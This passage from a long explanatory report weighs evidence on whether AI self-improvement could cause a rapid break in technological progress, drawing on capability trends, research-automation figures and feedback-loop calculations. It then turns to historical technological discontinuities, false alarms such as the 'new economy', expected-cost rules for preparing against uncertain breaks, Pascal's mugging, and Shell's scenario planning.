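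The delays affect how much time anyone would have to respond. Davidson and colleagues consider a transition within minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because training a new model takes about three months. They find three scenarios fairly plausible:

- In the gradual one, software and chip design are not enough, and progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 before all three loops together speed it up.
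- In the bumpy one, software improves rapidly but stalls after a gain of about a thousandfold, and slower growth through chips follows.
- In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months and shortens the delays in the other two loops.

For years, an observer in the gradual scenario would see little to contradict the second position.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that technology could enter a new regime even without a software loop. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while total AI research effort would grow about 25-fold a year if current trends continued. If AI now contributes 1 per cent as much as people do, total research effort would grow by 28 per cent in the first year and almost sixfold in the second, as in the earlier example of a small sector that outgrows a large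 one. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade.

This argument holds only if AI replaces human researchers rather than just assisting them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be less explosive where researchers need slow or expensive experiments, as in drug development.

### Are capabilities improving faster?

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts results from many AI tests on one scale. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. That was about 90 per cent faster than before, which implies an earlier rise of about 8 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the rise since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. The pace therefore increased once and has been fairly steady since.

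METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, instead measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model can complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates, including one by the UK AI Security Institute, are closer to four months. The difference is large for a planner, because task length would grow about 17-fold in a year at the 89-day rate and eightfold at the four-month rate.

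The measure has also reached its limit. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in spring 2026. Until METR has longer tasks, its chart cannot show whether the trend is speeding up or slowing down.

A steeper trend in capabilities does not show that AI has begun to sustain its own progress, partly because the shape of the curve depends on the scale. A gain of 15 points a year is a straight line on Epoch AI's index. For their calculations, Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of that index, so the same models show exponential growth on their scale.

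The inputs have also grown quickly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computation used to train models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and staff numbers at leading developers grew roughly two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Progress could speed up because developers spend more or find a better training method, even if AI contributes no more to research than before. Even so, April 2024 was a structural break for anyone who had planned on 8 points a year.

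Burtsev separates speed from feedback with a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much a small improvement in AI could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and other bottlenecks, and σ is how much harder the improvement makes the next one. Suppose an improvement could raise productivity by 10 per cent, half of that gain survives, and the next improvement is 8 per cent harder. R is then (0.10 × 0.5)/0.08, or about 0.6, so each improvement leads to a smaller one and the effect fades. If R is above 1, the effect grows with every development cycle.

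In Burtsev's basic model, adding computers or researchers speeds up progress without changing R. Growth can therefore be fast even when R is below 1. It can also look ordinary for a while after R passes 1, because the extra growth is very small at first. The length of the development cycle limits how fast growth can be. If R is 1.5 and a new model comes out every six months, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most half in each cycle, however much research a developer does.

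Watching one company may not be enough either. Suppose two developers each have an R of 0.6 from their own work and gain another 0.5 from the other's published methods and tools. Their combined R is 1.1, so progress can amplify itself across the industry even though it could not do so within either company alone.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI developers have begun to publish figures on this feedback, but most of the figures measure activity rather than progress. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents (AI systems that write and edit code by themselves) rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. Willison guesses that spending jumped in late July because staff gained access to a new model, later released as GPT-6 Astra.

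*RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude now writes 80 per cent of the code at Anthropic, up from less than 5 per cent before the company previewed its coding agent. Anthropic also found that the amount of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. More recently, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

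Evidence on research judgement is more mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, in which Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025. Recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging. An August 2026 article listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* concludes from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

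Anthropic has found no sustained twofold speed-up in progress, which is compatible with an eightfold increase in code. If writing code takes 40 per cent of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the whole job takes 65 per cent as long (0.6 + 0.4/8), so the researcher works only about 1.5 times as fast.

### Can the loop sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating even if developers stopped adding researchers and computing power. They multiply three numbers, and the loop sustains itself if the result is above 1:

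1. The first is how many per cent more efficient AI algorithms eventually become when research effort rises by 1 per cent. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled every year, so they set this number at 1.
2. The second is how much research effort increases with each extra point on Epoch AI's index. This is the least certain of the three.
3. The third is how strongly better algorithms raise the index. They use 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

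The loop therefore sustains itself if one extra point raises research effort by more than 15 per cent (1 divided by 6.5). To estimate the actual increase, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Models had improved by about 16 points since early 2025, when AI did not clearly benefit engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (ln 4 divided by 16), so the product of the three numbers is a little under 0.6.

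This result depends heavily on the inputs. The table repeats the calculation with other figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite:

| Gain in research effort over 16 points | If efficiency triples every year | If efficiency grows tenfold every year |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 1.6-fold | 0.19 | 0.39 |

The tenfold rate is a 2026 estimate that covers all sources of better algorithms, not only those used in the first stage of training. The twofold gain is the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey. The 1.6-fold gain is roughly what a fourfold gain for staff would produce if human work is only a third of research input and computing power is the rest.

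The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, so the lower rows are more plausible. However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the entire fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each point would have added about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold.

In METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two of the authors call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The evidence suggests that the self-improvement loop does not yet sustain itself, but it is not strong enough for a planner to rely on.

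A loop that passes the threshold may also fall back below it. Suppose training needs two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Even if that process needed no computing, the total would still be 50. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt, because progress is fast until the other process limits it.

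A shortage of computing power could also slow the loop. Gundlach and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. If new algorithms help mainly in large training runs, automated researchers could discover many improvements that bring little benefit until someone builds more computers.

### What the economy shows

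Narayanan and Kapoor stress the difference between deployment and diffusion. A company can offer a new feature to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but years may pass before many of them rely on it. According to AI as Normal Technology, almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models were released, fewer than 1 per cent of its users turned to them on a given day. The share of US doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 11 per cent in 2023 and 12 per cent in 2024.

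These figures are now old. Use of the thinking models, which the first figure measures, rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, because ChatGPT then chose the model automatically. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between a capability and a product, but it also shows that a delay between the two can end quickly, in this case with a single release.

AI has so far had little effect on businesses. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives in a 2026 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years, which implies slightly fewer workers. Both gains are less than half a per cent a year. An average can hide larger effects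 on particular firms or groups of workers, and executives may be poor judges of what AI will do.

Physical and political obstacles also support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Better software cannot remove such obstacles, and disputes over electricity supply may add to them.

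However, the absence of unusual change in economic totals does not rule out a regime change, because the third position also predicts this for now. A small sector has little effect on a total, even if it is growing fast. The software loop could also run largely inside AI companies, where researchers can use a new model immediately without waiting for customers, regulators or other industries to adapt. Investors pay for much of this research, so it can continue before AI earns much money.

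Cunningham and colleagues describe this as an acceleration in narrow capabilities. AI could become much better at improving algorithms, coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and remain of limited use in messier work. GDP would then change little even if the loop sustained itself. GDP also leaves out some of the benefit to users, who appear to value chatbots at far more than AI companies earn from them.

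*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, makes a related objection. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The objection is sound, but it removes only one argument for the first position and does not show that the later effects will be sudden.

### What would change each side's mind

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a disappointing or impressive new model should not change anyone's view of their thesis, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. They think self-improving AI would not become superintelligent, because it could not overcome obstacles in the outside world by redesigning itself. They admit in AI as Normal Technology that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved, and that they would then probably be completely wrong.

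The strongest evidence against them would be people and organisations changing how they work soon after a new capability appears, without years of adjustment. They plan to turn their leaderboard for AI agents into an early-warning system for capabilities that could transform a field. Each time AI reaches such a capability, their claim that adoption is slow can be tested directly.

The best test of the second position would be to hold staff and computing power constant and see whether AI progress kept accelerating. If it did, the loop would be sustaining itself. Developers rarely hold these inputs constant, so outsiders need estimates of how much each new model adds to research. If several models in a row each raised research effort by more than 15 per cent per point, that would be strong evidence against the second position. If the gain stayed near 9 per cent or fell, the evidence for the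 position would become stronger.

If AI took over nearly all research at a leading developer and progress sped up once but then slowed again, the case for a software explosion would become much weaker. Davidson and colleagues could still expect an explosion through chips, though that might take years longer. One failed prediction about software would therefore not settle the whole dispute.

People also disagree about what "recursive self-improvement" means. According to METR, some writers use the term for any feedback from AI into AI research, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or for a process that runs without people. Such feedback has already happened, so a headline about recursive self-improvement is little evidence of the other two.

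Forecasts require the same care. In August 2025, experts gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast can be reasonable alongside either of the earlier ones, because an AI that can replace researchers may still be limited by computing power or by discoveries getting harder.

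Developers could settle part of the dispute by publishing more data. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how developers split research budgets between people and computing, and how many technical advances come from AI. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the staff alone would achieve little, adding automated researchers without more computing power would probably achieve little too.

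### Adapt as harms appear, or prepare in advance?

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, the capacity to respond quickly to harms that nobody can predict. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight Institute in May 2026, they argue against exceptional measures. According to Downes, who does not really agree with them, they object that such measures tend to restrict activity because of harms that have not yet occurred, limit people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal government. They also argue that drastic controls could make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

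Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replies to a writer who agrees that the economic effects look normal so far but considers the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons serious enough to justify restricting what companies can release. These two views are consistent because an attacker can use AI before a whole industry adopts it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that their arguments about the economy and safety are largely separate, so a reader can accept one without the other.

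MacAskill and Moorhouse think that waiting for harms to appear could leave too little time to respond. If the events of the past century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide on one of his replies. They also compare the problem to a century in which technology advances at its normal speed but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day, and so has much less time to understand it.

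They propose several preparations that governments and others can begin now:

- spread data centres and chip supply chains across democratic countries, and keep advanced AI available to many parties, to prevent an extreme concentration of power
- make the politicians and executives who control AI more competent and accountable
- build AI tools that help people make decisions and reach agreements
- remove rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use AI
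- begin work on laws for new questions, such as the rights of digital beings
- teach decision-makers about the possible transition before it starts

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people should not leave all these problems for advanced AI to solve later. Some would arrive before AI that people can trust to solve them, and some solutions become impossible if people wait. For example, countries might agree to share power while it is still unclear who will lead, but once one country is ahead, it would have less reason to agree.

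Both sides believe that institutions change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's effects will also be slow, because most of them depend on institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that technology could advance faster than institutions can adapt. They disagree largely about which effects require institutions to adapt first. A hospital has to reorganise its work before AI can change how it treats patients, but an AI developer can use a new model in its own research the day the model is ready.

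Resilience also takes time to build, which is the main weakness of relying on it. If a dangerous capability doubled every four months and a defence took two years to put in place, the capability would grow 64-fold in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. But a government that prepares early, by designing detailed rules for a transition nobody has seen, may prepare for the wrong one.

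Some measures make sense on either view. Narayanan and Kapoor report many areas of agreement with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario describes rapid progress towards superintelligence. In September 2025 the two groups were working on a joint statement, and both have taken part in efforts to agree on indicators that could show which side is right. Narayanan and Kapoor add that even policies everyone supports will be hard to carry out, and that governments that fail at these have little hope of managing radical ones.

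*Radical Optionality*, a policy proposal, assumes that there is a real possibility AI will transform the world within ten years, and that the form this would take is deeply uncertain. It recommends that governments build the capacity to respond to a broad range of outcomes. A government could follow this advice without deciding which side is right, as long as it accepts that such a rapid transformation is possible.

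## How much to prepare for a break that may not come

A government may spend money preparing for a rapid transformation by AI that never happens, and a utility may do the same for a sudden change in demand. How much to prepare depends on how often breaks occur, how reliable warnings of them are, and how much loss the preparation would prevent.

### How often technological trends jump

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, tried to find out how often technological progress jumps far ahead of its trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the project updated until 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, such as bridge spans, ship sizes and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The researchers call such a jump a discontinuity and measure it in years of progress at the old rate:

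size = (new value − previous value) / past progress per year − years elapsed

Suppose a technology that had been gaining 2 units a year went from 600 units to 800 in five years. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 100 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. A discontinuity of at least 100 years counts as large. It also counts as robust if a researcher judged that the new value was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend.

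| Size of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 88 | 20 of 38 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 of 38 |
| 100 years or more, and robust | 14 | 12 of 38 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that produced the 14 large, robust discontinuities: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, a German long-range gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missile, and a superconductor from 1987. Some famous inventions are not on the list. Penicillin, for example, caused no discontinuity in US syphilis deaths, which fell fastest shortly before doctors could have used it widely.

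A discontinuity is different from a regime change. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it lost money, and apparently nobody built a larger one for forty years. By contrast, the jump in European book production around the time of the printing press was not much larger than the jumps in other nearby centuries, but the doubling time then fell from 104 years to 43.

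Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity, so a discontinuity may be a sign that faster progress will follow. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

The size of a discontinuity also depends on the trend it is measured against. If ship sizes had been growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early. But the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison had grown more like a hyperbolic curve, and on that trend the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

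Planners could have foreseen some of the jumps. Until 1919 ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record crossing time until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to do so was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Planners could have anticipated this from the speed and range of aeroplanes, but not from crossing times. Grace makes a similar point about missiles.

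### What the count can and cannot show

AI Impacts' figures do not show how common discontinuities are in general, because the researchers went looking for them. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how they collected about 90 suggestions from acquaintances, online questions, image searches for abrupt-looking graphs and a public appeal, then pursued the cases for which they could find data. Discover magazine reported that the project offered between $50 and $500 for a strong example. AI Impacts therefore treats its results as, at best, a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump.

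Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were probably not thinking about discontinuities, and judged that 12 of them had shown a big one. He assumed that a third of those, or 8 per cent of the list, would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large and robust discontinuity.

An AI Impacts researcher replied that the project had investigated eight of the technologies Sempere had looked at and found large, robust discontinuities in three, which is close to Sempere's assumption. But eight cases is a small sample, and Sempere relied mostly on encyclopedia articles and his own judgement.

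The yearly rate is more useful to a planner. AI Impacts found about 0.1 large, robust discontinuities per trend per century, or about a 0.1 per cent chance a year, and Sempere found roughly the same rate. At that rate, a trend has about a 2 per cent chance of such a jump during a 20-year plan.

The agreement is partly luck. AI Impacts' choice of trends pushes its rate up, but its records include thousands of years of slow ancient history, which push it down. Most of the discontinuities came after 1800, so the rate for modern technologies could be higher than 0.1 per cent. Also, if a plan depends on ten independent trends, each with a 2 per cent chance of a jump, the chance that at least one jumps is 18 per cent.

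### False alarms and false reassurance

People announce new eras much more often than such jumps occur. ITIF's *Technology Feels Like It’s Accelerating*, an opinion piece from a US technology policy think tank, collects several examples. In 1900 the writer Henry Adams saw an electric dynamo in Paris and felt his "historical neck broken" by entirely new forces. In 1970 the futurist Alvin Toffler thought the changes around him were probably more important than the industrial revolution. In 2014 Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT announced a second machine age.

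ITIF's own figures support Adams, although it concludes that people have long mistaken their own time for an exceptional one. The number of motor vehicles registered in the United States rose from 8,000 in 1900 to 22 million in 1926, and electric utilities produced about 35 times as much power in 1926 as in 1902. A long record of claims that the present is exceptional is a good reason to give the next one a low probability, but not to assume it is wrong.

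*Are we living in a time of particularly rapid social change?* (Kavanagh, Lightfoot and Lilley, 2021) is a more careful test of the claim that society is changing unusually fast. It compares US records for recent decades with earlier ones in seven areas, including health, religion and work, and concludes that Americans were not living through particularly rapid social change, at least compared with 1900 to 1950.

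Yearly population growth varied more than three times as much in the first half of the twentieth century as in the second. The mix of occupations changed less than half as much in recent years as in the 1900s or the 1940s. But the richest 1 per cent have taken a growing share of income since 1980, and acceptance of same-sex relationships doubled between about 1993 and 2012.

Kavanagh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can add divorce rates to life expectancy to get one overall speed of change. They left out technology and chose some of their measures from a scale of stressful life events, so their result partly shows that American lives have become less turbulent. A planner can take little reassurance about the future from this result, because they think their data fit a pattern of long stability interrupted by short revolutionary bursts, which are practically impossible to predict.

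The "new economy" of the late 1990s shows that a real change can produce a false alarm. US labour productivity had grown by about 1.5 per cent a year since the early 1970s, then grew by about 3 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004. Enthusiasts claimed that computers and the internet had permanently raised growth, and some thought recessions would no longer happen. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, and a recession began in 2001. After 2004 productivity growth fell back to roughly its old rate.

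The surge was real, but it lasted only about ten years and was already half over when forecasters raised their long-run estimates. A planner who assumed 3 per cent annual growth would continue after 2004 would have overestimated output per hour in 2014 by about 16 per cent.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many economists made the opposite mistake. US output and inflation had been much steadier since the mid-1980s, a period they called the Great Moderation. In a 2004 speech with that title, Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, noted that the variability of output growth had fallen by half. He attributed much of this to better monetary policy and was optimistic that the improvement would last. Between late 2007 and mid-2009 the US economy shrank by about 4 per cent, and unemployment later reached 10 per cent.

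A calm period can make a later shock worse if planners reduce their safety margins. Suppose a bank keeps enough capital to absorb a loss three times the standard deviation of its yearly results. If those results follow a bell curve, a larger loss should occur about once in 740 years. But if the bank measured the standard deviation during unusually calm years and the true figure is twice as high, it should expect such a loss about once in 15 years.

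In *Accelerating change but not necessarily an inflection point*, Meisel (2024) argues that policymakers who overemphasise change may overlook past lessons that still apply. They also risk "inflection-point fatigue", in which people who have heard false alarms ignore the claim that this time is different, even when it is true. Meisel wants decision-makers to be clear about what counts as an inflection point.

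The overuse goes back to at least 2012, when The Diplomat's *U.S. at Inflection Point* complained that influential people kept using the term without a clear meaning. When asked to define it, General Martin Dempsey, then the top US military officer, said the situation "feels to me like it's a strategic inflection point". Some people who make such claims also have a stake in them. According to Miller Center's *The unbearable lightness of foresight*, pundits who had loudly backed winners or losers in the US elections were especially prone to see a historic turning point.

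### When preparation is worth its cost

A planner who cannot know whether a break is coming can still compare the cost of preparing with the cost of being unprepared. Let p be the probability of a break during the planning period and C the cost of preparing. Let L be the avoidable loss, the part of the damage that preparation would prevent. The rest of the damage happens either way, so the comparison can leave it out:

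| Choice | Cost if a break comes | Cost if none comes | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | C | C | C |
| Do not prepare | L | 0 | p × L |

Preparing is the better choice when the probability of a break (p) times the loss that preparing would avoid (L) is greater than the cost of preparing (C), which means p must be greater than C/L. If preparing costs $2 million and would avoid a loss of $50 million, the threshold is 2/50, or 4 per cent. With a 2 per cent chance of a break, the expected avoidable loss is $1 million, which is less than the cost of preparing, so not preparing is the better choice.

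Now suppose that a warning sign, such as an alarm from a forecast monitor, appears in 80 per cent of real breaks and in 10 per cent of other cases. In 1,000 similar cases, the planner can expect these results:

| | Sign | No sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No break | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

A break follows in 16 of the 114 cases where the sign appears, so seeing the sign raises the probability of a break from 2 to about 14 per cent. The expected avoidable loss is then 7, and preparing costs 2, so the planner should prepare even though there is an 86 per cent chance that no break will come.

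A planner who prepares whenever the sign appears will prepare 114 times in 1,000 cases, and 98 of those times no break will follow. The total cost is 428, made up of 228 for the preparation and 200 for the four breaks that came without a sign. Never preparing would cost 1,000, and always preparing would cost 2,000. A manager who reviews only one decision to prepare will probably see a false alarm, so it is fairer to judge the planner on the whole series.

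With these rates for the sign, preparing after it appears is worthwhile as long as the initial probability of a break is above about 0.5 per cent. The estimate of 2 per cent could therefore be almost four times too high without changing the decision.

Counting the same evidence twice would cause a more serious error. A second sign of the same quality would raise the probability from 14 to 57 per cent if it were independent of the first, but it may add nothing if it comes from the same data or expert.

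The example also shows the harm done by inflection-point fatigue. If people overuse a warning until it appears in half of the cases without a break, the probability of a break after a warning drops to about 3 per cent, which is below the threshold, so the planner is right to ignore the warning. The total cost goes back up to 1,000 because the planner no longer prepares for the 16 breaks that follow a warning. In this example, a warning stops being useful once it appears in more than 39 per cent of cases without a break.

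Planners can also get L wrong by using the total damage. If a break would cost 500 but preparation would prevent only 50 of that, the threshold is still 4 per cent, not 0.4 per cent. Each further measure has its own threshold, based on its cost and the additional loss it would prevent. A second measure that costs 10 and would prevent another 50 has a threshold of 20 per cent, so the planner in the example should take only the first.

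### When to wait for more information

Planners can often put off the decision until they know more. Waiting saves the cost of preparing if no break comes, but proof of a break may arrive too late for the measure to work. Let q be the chance that it does. If the planner will eventually learn for certain whether a break is coming, the expected cost of waiting is

p × (C + q × (L − C))

Starting now costs C. Waiting is therefore cheaper when

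q < C × (1 − p) / (p × (L − C))

If the probability of a break (p) is 14 per cent, the cost of preparing (C) is 2 and the loss from being unprepared (L) is 50, the planner should wait for proof of the break if the chance that it comes too late is below about 26 per cent.

That chance depends on the lead time of the measure. Suppose proof is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the eight years before the damage, and starting now would always be early enough:

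| Lead time | Chance that proof comes too late | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of starting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12.5% | 1.1 | 2 |
| 2 years | 25% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 4 years | 50% | 3.6 | 2 |
| 8 years | 100% | 7.0 | 2 |

The planner should delay the one-year measure and start the four-year and eight-year measures now, even though the chance of a break is the same for all three. In practice, proof of a break is rarely complete, so waiting is less attractive than it looks in the table.

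Paying to shorten the lead time may be better than either starting now or simply waiting. Suppose spending 0.3 on designs and permits cuts a four-year lead time to one year and leaves the other costs unchanged. Waiting then has a total expected cost of 1.4, compared with 2 for starting now and 3.6 for waiting without the designs and permits. The Northwest's power planners used the same reasoning when they separated preparing a plant from building it.

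Whether to start now also depends on how much of the cost the planner can recover if the measure turns out to be unnecessary. If the planner could later sell unneeded equipment for three-quarters of its price, starting now would cost only about 0.7 on average, which is less than the cost of waiting, even for the one-year measure. If the planner could recover nothing, as with a half-built nuclear plant, waiting would be more valuable. A long lead time therefore doesn't justify rushing into a commitment that makes sense only if the old trend continues.

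### Losses that cannot be reversed

The avoidable loss L depends on how long the damage lasts. Suppose a break costs 5 a year until someone reverses it, preparation would prevent all of this, and the planner discounts future losses by 4 per cent a year. With preparation still costing 2, the thresholds are:

| Duration of the damage | Avoidable loss today | Probability above which to prepare |
|---|---|---|
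| 3 years | 14 | 14% |
| 17 years | 61 | 3.3% |
| Permanent | 125 | 1.6% |

Lake Veluwe took seventeen years to clear after the authorities cut its phosphorus load. A planner who assumed such a lake would recover in three years would set the probability threshold for preparing more than four times too high. Hysteresis therefore justifies preparing at a lower probability, even if the yearly damage is no worse.

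Averages are a poor guide when a loss would end the organisation. A planner with 1,000 separate projects can absorb the four breaks that come without a sign, but a small utility with one large plant may not survive a single mistake. For such a utility, L should include everything it could have achieved later. Small risks also add up when repeated, so a company that accepts a 2 per cent chance of ruin every year has about a one-in-three chance of failing within 20 years.

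### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The rule can seem to justify almost any preparation. If preparation costs 2 and someone describes a possible loss of 10 trillion, the threshold probability is one in 5 trillion. Few people could show that even a far-fetched story is less likely than that, so whoever invented the largest disaster would decide how the budget is spent.

Yudkowsky named a version of this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, after Blaise Pascal's argument that a chance of infinite reward is worth a finite sacrifice. In Bostrom's 2009 version, an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth more than the wallet.

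One reply is that larger claims deserve lower probabilities. If a claimed loss is ten times as large but a hundred times less likely, the expected loss falls to a tenth. This works against people who exaggerate a risk by simply claiming a larger loss. But nobody has shown that probabilities always fall fast enough to offset the larger losses, and there may be good evidence for a vast loss.

Another reply is that opposite possibilities may cancel out. If there is no evidence either way, preparing might cause the disaster as easily as prevent it. The same reply applies to Pascal's original argument, since some other god might punish the belief he recommends. The reply fails once there is evidence that the preparation is more likely to help than to harm.

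A planner could also ignore any risk with a probability below some limit. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. But small risks add up. If a planner ignores 10,000 independent risks of one in 20,000 each, the chance that at least one of them happens is 39 per cent. The limit would have to apply to the combined risk, but planners can group risks in different ways.

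Or the planner can cap how much any loss counts. If no loss counts for more than 10,000, a measure that costs 2 is never worth taking at a probability below 0.02 per cent. But the planner then treats harm beyond the cap as if it didn't matter, which is hard to defend when the harm is to people.

None of these replies is completely satisfactory, but the problem barely affects the 14 per cent example. That figure depends on rates that a planner could estimate from past cases, and the decision stays the same even if the initial probability is almost four times too high. At one in a trillion there are no comparable cases, so the planner cannot tell whether the true figure is a thousand times higher or lower, and either error could reverse the decision.

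## Planning when the structure may change

Better extrapolation is little help in choosing how to prepare for a possible break. More data make a forecast more accurate only while the structure holds. Suppose yearly growth in demand varies by about 1.2 percentage points around its average. With 25 years of figures, a planner's estimate of that average is typically off by 0.24 points, and with 100 years by 0.12. If a regime change then cuts growth by four points, both forecasts will be about four points too high.

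*Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) cites a review of the best-known US economic forecasters' record since 1970. They did well for more than half of the period but made large errors on four occasions. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that US output would grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982, but it fell by 1.8 per cent. Pierre Wack, who ran long-range planning at the oil company Shell, thought forecasts were dangerous because they are usually right. Managers come to rely on them, and the forecasts then fail when a major shift makes whole strategies obsolete.

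*Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* uses the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where people do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely different inputs are, or which outcomes matter most. Planners have developed several methods for such cases, all of which involve working out how a plan would perform if its assumptions failed.

### Scenario planning at Shell

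Until the early 1970s, Shell based its plans on forecasts. The planning system it introduced in 1965 looked six years ahead, and managers had unconsciously designed it for a world of "more of the same". Longer-range studies then suggested that the oil market would soon switch from oversupply to shortage. In 1971, Shell began to experiment with scenarios, which are internally consistent accounts of different ways the future could go.

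The first set had four scenarios, with different assumptions about economic growth, producer governments' taxes and competition from coal and nuclear power. Shell's top managers could do nothing with them, because the scenarios only put numbers on uncertainties everyone already knew about.

Wack's team then tried to separate outcomes that past events had already determined from those that were still open. His example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows that the rain has fallen can predict that high water will reach Rishikesh, at the foot of the Himalayas, within two days, and Benares less than a week after that.

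For oil, the team found the settled part in the producing countries' interests. Demand was growing so fast that most of them would reach the limits of their capacity by 1976. The rest had little reason to pump more, because they would already earn more than they could usefully spend. A government that can use $20 billion a year has to sell 2 billion barrels at $10 a barrel, but only 1 billion at $20. A higher price could therefore reduce supply for some years.

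In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios in two families. In the A family, supply broke down around 1975, when a price agreement with the producers came up for renegotiation. In the B family, the world somehow had enough oil. The team mainly used the B family to show managers what they would have to believe to keep their existing plans.

One B scenario needed three "miracles". Companies would have to find very large reserves in every oil province at once, and producers would have to pump the oil as fast as consumers wanted it. Finally, no war, disaster or unusual peak in demand could occur, because no spare capacity would be left. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil in each province at 30 per cent. With five independent provinces, the chance of finding enough in all of them would be about 0.2 per cent.

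The presentation impressed managers, but no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on it. Wack concluded that managers base their decisions on a mental picture of how their business works. This picture is an unwritten planning model, and he concluded that a study has no effect unless it changes the picture.

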